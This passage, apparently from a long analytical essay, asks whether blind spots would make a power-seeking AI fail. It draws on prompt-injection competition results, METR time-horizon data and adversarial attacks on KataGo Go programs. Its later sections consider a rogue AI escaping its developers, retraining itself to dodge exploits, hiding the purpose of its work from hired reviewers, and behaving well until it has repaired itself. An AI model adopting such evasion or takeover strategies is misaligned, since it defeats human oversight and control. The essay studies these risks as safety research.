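Other developers' models have improved at different speeds. On the general test, 20.8% of attackers succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within 15 attempts, and 20.0% against its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since claimed that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that claim concerns jailbreaks, which are attempts by the user to get round a model's rules. Google's models have improved faster. When Dziemian and colleagues tried one collection of attacks, 45% worked on Gemini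 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

Most of these figures come from developers or from tests that developers helped to design. The security company Gray Swan, which ran the competition, launched an independent tracker in late 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. So the weakness is fading in some companies' models, but other new models still have it.

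### Rarer failures and vanished failures

A falling attack success rate means that blind spots are disappearing only if the model fails in fewer situations. The rate can also fall because each attack works less reliably or because the attackers have not yet found what works.

Figures for repeated attempts help to distinguish them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan test with strong attacks. One attempt succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% of the time and a hundred attempts 63% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figure for a hundred attempts would be:

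1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The real figure is much lower, so the failures must be concentrated in certain situations. Attacks succeeded easily in some situations, while in over a third, none of the hundred attempts worked. Opus 4.5 therefore looks more like the blind agent, which fails at particular things, than the careless one, which fails occasionally at everything. The match is imperfect, though. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, but many did not.

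In the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model also rose with the number of attempts, roughly in a straight line and with no sign that attackers were running out of weaknesses to exploit. But attackers could reuse an attack that had worked in one scenario on another, so this does not mean that they kept finding new blind spots.

The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

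Old tests can also make models look more robust than they are. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with 22 models and about 1.8 million attempts. Every model eventually failed at every behaviour tested, and on a selection of the attacks, most models failed at nearly all behaviours within ten tries. TechFeed reports that by mid-2026, Claude models resisted the test based on that competition so well that it was no longer informative, and Anthropic replaced it. Every model still sometimes fails the replacement, which is the general test in the table. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) similarly explains that the company's latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, so the company trained an automated attacker to look for the remaining vulnerabilities.

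Some failures may have disappeared. In 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted in the 2026 competition, nobody got Opus 4.5 to misbehave. This contrasts clearly with the earlier competition, although the scenarios were different and Opus 4.5 faced only about 12,000 attempts, compared with an average of about 80,000 per model the year before. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5, with Anthropic's own software around it, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. But even if those scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent encounters, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in fifty.

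On premise 1, the evidence supports a weaker claim than "blind spots never go away". The best language models fail much less often than their predecessors, and finding a failure takes more work. But testers have generally found failures again when they tried new attacks or moved to a new setting. Because failures are rarer, an AI is less likely to run into one by chance. The extra work deters casual attackers, but a government that believed an AI was trying to take power would presumably be willing to make a few hundred thousand attempts.

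### Breaking rules and failing at a goal

Many of these tests measure whether a model breaks its developer's rules, but a misaligned AI might not be trying to follow them. A model that explains how to plagiarise an essay has broken OpenAI's rules, but it may have understood the request perfectly and answered it well. If its goal were to please the user, it would have succeeded. High jailbreak rates are therefore poor evidence that an AI would fail at something it was trying to do.

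The sorting and maths tasks are better evidence because mistakes on them are clear, as when a model calls an obvious spam email harmless. But they are also the simplest tasks and the least like a bid for power.

Planted instructions are harder to classify. An AI that would drop its own plans to obey a stranger's email would have great difficulty carrying out a plot. But Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from how models learn to follow instructions. An AI with firm goals of its own might treat a stranger's orders as mere information and ignore them, or it might still have the habit of obedience from its training. The tests can't show which is more likely, because every agent in them was working for someone else.

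## A probability model of rare failures in a long pursuit

An AI that rarely fails may still fail if it faces enough situations. A simple formula shows how fast rare failures add up and how much recovery helps. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates for any real system.

Suppose an agent has to get through *N* situations to gain power. A share *e* of them trigger a blind spot, and each time this happens the agent recovers with probability *c*. One unrecovered failure ends the pursuit. Each situation therefore ends it with probability *e*(1 − *c*), and the agent gets through all of them with probability

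(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ᴺ

With 1,000 situations, the formula gives:

| Share that trigger a blind spot (*e*) | Chance of recovery (*c*) | Average number of unrecovered failures in 1,000 situations | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 61% |

In the first row, one situation in a thousand triggers the blind spot and the agent never recovers. It meets one trigger on average, but it has a 37% chance of meeting none and succeeding. If it recovers from nine triggers in ten, only one situation in ten thousand is fatal, and its chance of success rises to 90%.

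In the third row, an opponent has turned one situation in twenty into a trap. The agent now falls into about 50 traps and gets out of about 45, so its chance of success is below 1%. An agent that gets out of 99 traps in 100 succeeds 61% of the time, because raising the recovery rate from 90% to 99% cuts the number of fatal failures by a factor of ten.

We can't tell from the formula whether opponents could raise *e* this far, or how often real agents recover. It also assumes both rates are known. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent has no fatal blind spot and a 50% chance that two in every thousand situations are fatal. The average is still one fatal situation in a thousand, as in the first row, but the chance of success is 57% instead of 37%. Someone unsure how common the triggers are should therefore give the agent better odds than the average rate suggests.

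### Trying again

If ten independent attempts each have a 37% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.63¹⁰, or about 99%. But if the attempts are made by ten copies of an agent that share a blind spot and go through the same situations, the chance stays at about 37%, because all ten fail if the trigger is present and all succeed otherwise.

Copies that share a blind spot fail together if they also meet the same trigger. If they work in ten different countries and meet triggers only by chance, some will probably avoid them, and 99% is about right. But they could all meet the same trigger because every route to the goal goes through it, or because an opponent who has beaten one copy uses the same trick on the rest. If there is a one-in-five chance that every route contains a fatal trigger, no number of attempts can raise the chance of success above 80%.

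Real agents often fail at the same tasks every time. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI agents, runs them several times on each of its tasks, which are mostly in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin flip, six attempts at a task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time.

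GPT-5 would therefore fail to solve about a third of these tasks even with ten attempts at each. Some of those may be too hard for it, so they aren't all evidence of blind spots.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI systems and 228 METR tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. When a system attempted a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result 83% of the time. That figure would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent, with the success rates that METR's method predicts.

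### Changing tactics

Changing tactics can help where repetition doesn't. Suppose that each time the agent runs into its blind spot, every new tactic has a 50% chance of getting around it, independent of the others. The agent then recovers 87.5% of the time with three alternatives and 99.2% with seven. Against the opponent who sets a trap in one situation in twenty, its chance of overall success is 0.2% with three alternatives and 68% with seven.

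However, the calculation assumes that no single misunderstanding spoils all seven tactics, and that the agent always notices when a tactic has failed. If it overlooks 5% of its failures, it can recover from at most 95% of them, which limits its overall chance of success to about 8% even with unlimited tactics.

### Surviving a failure

Under this formula, a single unrecovered failure ends the pursuit, which makes success much less likely. In the third row of the table, the agent has an average of five such failures and almost no chance of success. If it could survive five, its chance would be about 62%, and if it could survive ten, about 99%.

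So the consequences of a failure matter a lot. An agent that loses some money in a bad trade can carry on with what it has left, but one that reveals its plan to people who can shut it down may not get another chance. Some failures don't end the pursuit but make further failures more likely, for example by showing an opponent what works against the agent.

### Ord's half-life

Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied almost the same formula to real agents. METR had introduced a measure called the time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. So an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

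Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. This is the formula above with minutes in place of situations, and with *e*(1 − *c*) as the chance of failing in each minute. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If *T*₅₀ is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

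(1/2)^(*t*/*T*₅₀)

The 80% horizon, *T*₈₀, is the length at which this chance is 0.8. Taking logarithms gives

*T*₈₀/*T*₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

An agent that has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% should therefore be able to do tasks only about a third as long. As a check, an agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three stretches of work has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, chance of completing all three.

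METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system at the time, were 59 minutes and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough to the model's prediction, given how noisy the data were. He took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks are chains of steps in which failing any one step means failing the task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

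The constant-risk model fits the data on people poorly, which is a reason not to extend this reasoning too far. METR's human testers completed about half of the 90-minute tasks. If their risk of failure had been constant, they would have completed only about 0.4% of the twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting mistakes, or that the average mixes testers of different abilities. With a constant risk, people would also finish a full day's work only about one time in forty. People do finish projects that take years, so a short half-life on METR's tasks does not show that an AI would fail in a long bid for power.

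### The gap for Claude Opus 4.5

The half-life model fits Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on METR's original set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes.

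One explanation is that Opus 4.5 had blind spots that made it fail certain short tasks, although it could do many that were much longer. Another is that its risk of failure fell as a task went on, perhaps because it had more chances to correct itself.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the constant-risk hypothesis in favour of a falling risk for AI agents in general, because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a curve that allows the risk to rise or fall during a task, and the best fit for every system had a falling risk. But Opus 4.5 still puzzled Ord, because its risk seemed to fall at about the same rate as other systems' risk, which would not explain its unusually large gap.

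A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant risk look like a falling one. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of its tasks (the hard ones) and ten hours on the rest. Its risk is constant within every task, but its 80% horizon across all of them is about 7 minutes, roughly one sixth of its 50% horizon of about 43 minutes. The agent fails most of the long hard tasks, so its successes on longer tasks come mainly from the easy group. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

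Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that, in general, the usual success curves can't rule out a risk that rises during a task, however precisely someone measures the curves. But repeated attempts can help. If the risk is constant within each task, the chance of succeeding twice at a task equals the chance of succeeding once at a similar task twice as long. This holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided the short and long tasks have the same mixture.

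When Zhao applied this idea to METR's data, requiring two successes from the leading systems typically had the same effect as making the task only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. This suggests that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, or that tasks get harder for AI faster than the time people need increases. However, the result depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and it disappears on METR's newer set of tasks if one keeps only those that METR timed people doing. Zhao also relied on AI assistants for much of the mathematics. It is still unclear whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it goes on.

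### What the fitted curve hides

METR fits one smooth curve to all of an agent's results and reads both the 50% and 80% horizons from it. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, then the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). The ratio between the horizons therefore depends only on *β*, which a few odd results can change a lot.

Failures on very easy tasks have a large effect on the curve. Under the fitted curve, such failures should almost never happen, so when they do, fitting them flattens the whole curve. METR (2026), in a research note on its modelling choices, tested this by treating Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve its task results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. So a large gap between the two horizons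 may partly reflect a few failures on trivial tasks, and failing more of those tasks can raise an agent's 50% horizon.

Poor performance on tasks of middling length can also distort the curve. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks one to two hours long, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. The two ranges together contained only 14 tasks.

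The figures for Opus 4.5 were also very uncertain, with METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon running from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. At the bottom of that range, 27 minutes would be a quarter of the 50% horizon, the same fraction as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR also found in March 2026 that a mistake had made all its curves slightly too flat, which exaggerated the gaps.

Fixing the mistake did not remove the gap for the newest system, Opus 4.6, which still had a ratio of about 0.10. But METR also tried other reasonable curves on recent systems, and these lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to Opus 4.6, its ratio would be about 0.30, close to what Ord's formula predicts.

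A long pursuit requires much higher reliability than 80%, and the choice of curve matters even more at those levels. Ord's half-life model would give Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while the curve implied by METR's two published figures would give it about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and the results would depend too much on the method.

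Even a perfect measurement of the horizon would not show how often an agent recovers from its mistakes, because, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes, the horizon already counts recovery during a task. An agent that makes many mistakes and fixes nearly all of them can have the same *e*(1 − *c*), and so the same horizon, as one that makes few mistakes and fixes none. But if an opponent arranged many more failures, the agent that is good at recovering would cope much better.

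### Newer horizons

Time horizons have become harder to measure as they have grown longer. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report in The Information that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week,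 and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

If GPT-6 Astra had a half-life of one working week, it would have about a 6% chance of working for four weeks without a fatal failure, and almost no chance of lasting a year. Three more doublings of the half-life, which would take less than a year at that pace, would raise the four-week figure to about 70%. So even if the half-life model were right, a low chance of success today would not be reassuring for long.

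Progress may be slower outside METR's standard tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In one of the new open-ended tasks, AI systems designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. A bid for power would presumably involve a lot of messy work of this kind, as well as opponents.

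## Arguments about avoiding opponents and repairing oneself

An opponent who wants to exploit an AI's blind spots first has to find them. With KataGo, this took about a million games against an unchanging copy. A power-seeking AI might never give anyone that opportunity, and it might fix its weaknesses before anyone could exploit them.

### Who holds still

The writer Gwern made this argument in 2023, in an online discussion of the Go result. Gwern thought it obvious that KataGo would have weaknesses, and was more interested in how hard this one had been to find. Attackers can often fool an image classifier within seconds. Wang and colleagues had unlimited queries to a frozen copy of KataGo, about the best position an attacker could hope for. Even so, after they patched the passing trick, they doubted that the adversary would ever beat the patched program and considered cancelling the run.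 They left it going because they had some idle graphics chips, and the adversary began to win a few days later.

Gwern concluded that weaknesses like this one would harm well-behaved AI systems more than rogue ones. The models that companies sell stay the same for long periods and answer questions from anyone who pays, so an attacker can take their time searching for flaws, and the company might not notice one more heavy user. A rogue AI that kept training larger versions of itself would be much harder to study. Its opponents would have no copy of it, and by the time they found a flaw in one version, it might be running another. Gwern expected each new version to be mostly immune to the old exploits.

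Gwern also suspected that exploits get harder to find as networks grow, which would give a rogue AI another reason to grow quickly. Current Go networks may be a thousand times too small to be free of most such flaws, according to a rough estimate that Gwern called speculative.

*Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports the point about access by noting that published attacks on machine-learning systems tend to ignore practical obstacles, such as getting access to the target. Users also tend to tailor these systems to their own needs, so it can be hard to tell whether an attack works without carrying it out. Opponents of an AI in hiding would then have to test the attack on the AI itself, which might warn it.

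Gwern's argument relies on both secrecy and change, and the Go experiments suggest that change alone offers limited protection. Wu's repair stopped the original adversary, but another 1,155 GPU-days of training made that adversary a serious threat again. This training would take little more than a day if it could be divided perfectly among a thousand GPUs.

An AI that keeps changing to avoid being exploited has to change faster than its opponents can find flaws. Suppose it replaces itself every 60 days, and its opponents need 15 days to find a flaw in each new version. They have a working exploit for 45 days out of every 60. If they need more than 60 days, they never have one that works on the current version. But they can only search like this if they get a copy of each version soon after it appears. This is possible with KataGo because its networks are public, but a rogue AI's presumably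 wouldn't be.

Old attacks may also work on new versions more often than the Go figures suggest. The adversary won only a few percent of its games against programs it had not trained on. An experienced player who watched the games thought this was partly because it had memorised sequences that suited KataGo's habits. The other programs misjudged the same final positions just as badly, but they sometimes escaped because they happened to play a different move earlier. People can use the attack more reliably. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that a Go player on the team needed only a few games of trial and error before frequently beating Leela Zero. An opponent who understands why an AI fails may therefore need much less time to beat the next version.

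### The developers' copy

The AI's developers are the most obvious exception to Gwern's argument, because they have a copy of it. They can put the copy in any situation they can simulate, as often as they like, without the original finding out. If the AI is still running on their computers, they also control whether it gets retrained, so it is about as frozen as KataGo was.

The best answer is that an escaped AI would have a strong reason to retrain itself soon, because its developers would be studying the old version. How much this would help depends on how well attacks carry over between related models, which researchers can measure. In the 2026 competition on planted instructions, many attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on other models, most of them from other companies. Opus 4.5 was the most robust model in the competition, so attacks that beat it may carry over unusually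 well. But a retrained AI would presumably resemble its old self more than Opus 4.5 resembles a competitor's model.

Retraining works much better if it targets a known weakness, as Wu's repair targeted the original attack. An escaped AI would have to guess which weaknesses its developers had found.

The developers also need a reason to look for blind spots that would make a model's bid for power fail. They routinely attack their models even when they suspect nothing, but most of those tests check whether a model can be persuaded to break rules or obey strangers. Finding these blind spots would take different tests, and probably some suspicion of the model.

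### A weapon that may not last

A commenter on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* pointed out that people could use adversarial examples against dangerous AIs, although most of the worry about them is that bad actors will use them against useful systems. For example, an AI that has secretly broken into a server may still have to talk to people every day. Those people can try one trick after another until it admits to the break-in, and then check whether the admission is true. The commenter also suggested, less seriously, using adversarial examples to fight robot armies.

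The commenter thought developers would ideally make an AI robust to almost everything but leave a few weak points that only the developers knew about. These weak points would be most useful once AIs can retrain themselves without permission, but by then the AIs may be able to remove them. The commenter didn't expect a lack of robustness to protect people very strongly, and guessed that solving robustness would do more good than harm.

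Adam Gleave, who wrote the essay and worked on the Go experiments, agreed that weaknesses in a powerful AI could be useful. He suggested that developers could build in weaknesses that would be as hard to find as a cipher is to break, unless you knew how they were made. But he thought that, if robustness can be solved in practice, transformative AI (AI that would change the world roughly as much as the industrial revolution did) would eventually make itself robust. The weaknesses would then be useful only while AIs were dangerous and deceptive enough to need tests that exploit them, but not yet able to repair themselves. Gleave thought this period "might be quite short", though the tests could still give an early warning.

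Blind spots could matter even if they last only a short time. If a test leads an AI to reveal its plans and the developers shut it down, it won't get the chance to repair itself later. The outcome therefore depends on whether AIs learn to repair their blind spots before or after they start doing things that such a test would expose. I expect the repair to come later, because deceiving people seems much easier than solving robustness. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes "hundreds and thousands of papers" on defending models, and the problem remains unsolved. But the repair would come first if an AI was patient enough to behave well until it had repaired itself, or if it got the solution from its developers.

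Another commenter objected to the essay's definition of success, which counts robustness as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. One way to meet that definition is to make sure that nobody tries. The commenter noted that an AI with exploitable flaws would no longer be exploitable in practice once it had taken over the world.

This is a good reason not to expect blind spots to undo a takeover, at least through deliberate attack. It doesn't explain how the AI would take over in the first place. A weaker version of the argument applies before the takeover, since every opponent the AI disarms, bribes or wins over is one fewer looking for its weaknesses.

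### Odds from 2023

In March 2023, Gleave's essay gave rough odds for when robustness would be solved:

| Robustness is solved | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

On these figures, there was an 80% chance that the first transformative systems would still be exploitable, which supports premise 1. But there was also a 65% chance that a solution would be found at some point, and Gleave's prediction that AIs would repair themselves depends on a solution existing.

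An early solution might come from a new idea, or robustness might keep improving along with capability. For example, image classifiers are harder to fool if they are first trained on more general data. Gleave thought a late solution was more likely because transformative AI would bring both money and labour to the problem. Much of the economy would depend on vulnerable systems, so spending on robustness might rival a country's defence budget, and AIs could do part of the research.

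Cryptography is an encouraging precedent for making AI systems robust. Codebreakers kept up with codemakers for most of the twentieth century. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, was still believed secure when Gleave wrote. If defences for AI systems improved in the same way, a misaligned AI would benefit too. It might develop the defences itself, or its developers might install them without knowing that it was misaligned.

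The argument that AI systems will never become robust is that better AI also makes attackers better. Human-level intelligence is evidently not enough for robustness, since people join cults and give away everything they own, even though they evolved among others who tried to manipulate them. However, Gleave thought a system might not need to be robust in advance if it could detect an attack and learn from it in time. This seemed easier to him, and researchers had studied it relatively little. But an attacker who knows that the system is learning can feed it misleading experiences.

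These odds are one researcher's guesses, and they predate most of the evidence on language-model agents. A later article from the University of Edinburgh quotes a report that found better understanding of models had helped attackers and defenders "without a clear winner". Some companies' progress against planted instructions by 2026 seems like a reason to raise the 20% somewhat, but not by much, because testers still got every model in that year's competition to misbehave.

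### Enemies and unfamiliar ground

An AI can avoid hostile situations only if it can gain power without provoking people. Carlsmith argues that seeking power creates opponents. This is hard to dispute in the long run, because people tend to object when someone takes away their control over their lives. The best reply is that the AI could gain a lot of power before anyone objected.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) reviews the evidence of real attacks and argues that a majority of real-world applications may have no immediate need for robust models, because attacks are unlikely or other precautions work better. An AI that looked like an ordinary business might also face few attacks. But the review concerns typical organisations, and it accepts that some have good reason to worry. An AI that a government suspected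 of trying to take power would surely have good reason too.

How much power an AI could gain before it reached that point depends partly on how closely people watch AI systems and how quickly they act on what they see. Discovery might not stop the AI, since insurgents and hacker networks often survive even when governments spend heavily on eliminating them.

Opponents may not need to exploit a blind spot. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) compares research on adversarial attacks to the codebreaking research of the 1990s, when complex mathematical attacks made for good academic papers. It predicts that attackers will reach most machine-learning systems through ordinary insecure software. The AI therefore has to protect its servers and passwords as well as its judgement, but this gives little support to the claim that blind spots would hinder it. If the police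 shut down a rogue AI by finding its data centre and cutting the power, the AI may not have made any systematic mistake.

Avoiding opponents does not protect an AI from failures that no opponent causes. AIhub's *Unsolved ML safety problems* (2021) separates resistance to attackers from resistance to rare events. For example, an ambulance in front of a green light or a flock of birds on the road can fool a self-driving car.

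An AI would probably run into rare events more often as it gained power, because it would keep having to do new things. Running a company of ten people gives little practice at running a country. In the probability model, an agent that met a trigger in one situation in a thousand and recovered nine times out of ten had a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 situations. If triggers were twenty times as common in the last hundred situations, that chance would fall to 75%.

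The agent's best response is to expand slowly, try new things on a small scale and ask for advice. This would work against many blind spots, but the delay gives the developers longer to study their copy. The approach also fails if a problem appears only at full scale. Researchers could test part of this dispute by giving agents gradually larger responsibilities and measuring whether their rate of serious errors rises.

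### Searching for an unseen flaw

A more basic difficulty with self-repair is that a system has to find a blind spot before it can fix it. KataGo's evaluations stayed confident until the trap closed, so they gave no earlier warning that it was misjudging loops. The repair began only after outsiders had shown Wu the problem, but it then went quickly. Wu reported in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that, within two months of adding positions with these loops to the training run, KataGo's predictions had changed dramatically in many of them.

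But an AI can search for flaws without suspecting any particular one. The adversary that beat KataGo started from random settings and was given no information about loops. Programmers do something similar with fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs until it fails. In 2023, a security researcher used one to find a flaw in AMD processors that let an attacker read passwords from memory. The affected designs went back several years, and AMD had presumably tested them carefully. An AI with enough computing power could train adversaries against copies of itself, and it would have better access to those copies than any opponent would.

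I think this is the strongest part of the self-repair argument, but it depends on having a reliable way to tell when the AI has failed. The rules of Go determine who won, and a fuzzer can detect that a program has crashed. But to test a plan for winning an election or deceiving a government, an AI needs a simulation of how people would react, which draws on its own understanding of people. If that understanding is wrong, the error that would make the plan fail in reality may also make it succeed in the simulation.

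The AI could get around a blind spot by asking someone who doesn't share it. Most amateur Go players could see that KataGo's loop of stones was in danger, so even a much weaker adviser can be useful. A rogue AI could hire people to review parts of its plans, or use models from other companies. It would have to hide the purpose of the work, though, and the models might share its blind spots. It could also learn from the results of its actions, but it would learn some lessons only through damaging mistakes.

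Testing a repair is also tricky. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave cites a finding that training image classifiers to withstand small changes to an image can make them look more robust than they are. The usual attacks stop working because they can no longer find the changes that would fool the network. But an attacker can still fool it with images prepared using a different network. An AI that tested its repairs only with the attack it had trained on could likewise overestimate its own robustness.

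Whether self-repair can keep up with outside attackers is an empirical question, and the Go experiments are a fairly good first test. Nine rounds of training against new adversaries left KataGo harder to beat but still beatable. Those experiments used limited computing power and a simple method, so they don't show that a highly capable AI would fail. A better test would let a capable model design its own repairs, then have a separate team attack a fresh copy.

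### Repair without changing goals

Retraining could also change the AI's goals. An AI with strategic awareness would care about this, since its successor might not pursue its current goals. It would face a version of the problem its developers failed to solve, which is how to train a more capable system that shares its maker's goals.

The best reason to think an AI could repair itself without changing its goals is that repairs can be narrow. Wu's repair changed only a tiny share of KataGo's training games, and KataGo still played to win afterwards. But this is weak evidence about other systems, because KataGo's training rewarded winning in every game, before and after the repair. A misaligned AI's goals would have come from training in a way its developers didn't intend, and the AI might not know how to reproduce them.

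Instead of changing its own network, the AI could put safeguards around it, like the hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. But someone would have to find a blind spot before anyone could write such a rule for it. The AI could also train a repaired version of itself and test that version's goals before handing over control, if it trusted its tests.

Researchers could test how serious this problem is by giving models a known goal, training them to resist attacks, and measuring whether they still pursue the goal in new situations. If the goal often changed, a cautious AI might put off repairing itself. Its blind spots would then stay the same, and anyone who had a copy could use it to find attacks that work.

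## Tests of whether agents notice failure and change tactics

An AI's chances of recovering from a blind spot depend heavily on whether it can tell that it has failed. Some failures are easy to notice, such as when a program returns an error message or a shop goes a week without a sale. In other cases, the AI believes it is succeeding. For example, it might bribe a guard who takes the money and then reports everything to the police.

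### Repeating what failed

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read the records of 63 failed attempts and sorted them by cause. About half came from a late-2023 version of GPT-4, and the rest from o1, an early reasoning model.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
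| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Incorrect reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

An agent that repeats failed actions might keep running the same command even though it produces an error every time. GPT-4 did something like this in more than a third of its failures, and o1 did it in about one in sixteen. Chance is unlikely to explain such a big difference, but the software around the models might explain some of it. GPT-4's software had it write one command at a time. At each step, o1's software had it suggest six commands, three of which ignored its current plan, and ran the one it rated highest. This could easily stop an agent from repeating failed actions. The software's effect hardly matters for the argument about power-seeking, though, since a misaligned AI could use similar software.

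The records also show agents changing tactics. In one debugging task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet added code in the wrong place and tried several times to repair the file with an editing command, which produced new errors. It then rewrote the whole file from scratch. On the same task, an older version of GPT-4 never worked out that it had misplaced a backslash. Kwa and colleagues concluded that time horizons grew mainly because models became more reliable, adapted better to mistakes, and improved at reasoning and using tools. They judged this from reading transcripts, and nobody ran an experiment to separate these causes.

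The agents did much worse when they had no test to run or other easy way to check their work, and every model then had trouble telling whether its solution was correct. Asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972, GPT-4o once looked for the tallest building *completed* in 1972. Its program ran without an error and returned a building, so GPT-4o had no obvious reason to reconsider. Half of o1's failures count as abandoning the task, including cases where it submitted a solution without checking it.

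The models also rarely looked for information before they needed it. They responded well to signs of failure but didn't seek them out. In one task, the instructions for a piece of software were in a file that the agents knew about, but they typically guessed how the software worked and opened the file only after an error.

Very few of METR's tasks penalized a single mistake, and the task environments changed little unless the agent changed them. METR scored the tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an unfamiliar problem. For tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. But between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points for both the messier and the tidier tasks.

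Agents still sometimes repeat themselves. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, describes a 2025 study in which coding agents reread files and repeated failed commands more often as their conversations got longer. The newest models may do this less.

### A business ruined by a late delivery

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs tested language-model agents on a much longer job, running a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email and sets prices, while a helper program stocks the machine and collects the cash. Each task is easy, but it is hard to keep doing them all sensibly for up to 2,000 messages, which in one case covered 222 simulated days.

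Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 in cash and inventory across five runs. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, ended with $844. But every model had runs that collapsed. Sonnet's lowest result was $476, and in at least one run it never sold anything.

Most collapses began in the same way:

1. The agent ordered goods and received an email with the expected delivery date.
2. On the morning of that date, it assumed that the goods had arrived and told the helper to stock the machine.
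3. The goods were not due until later in the day, so the helper reported an error.
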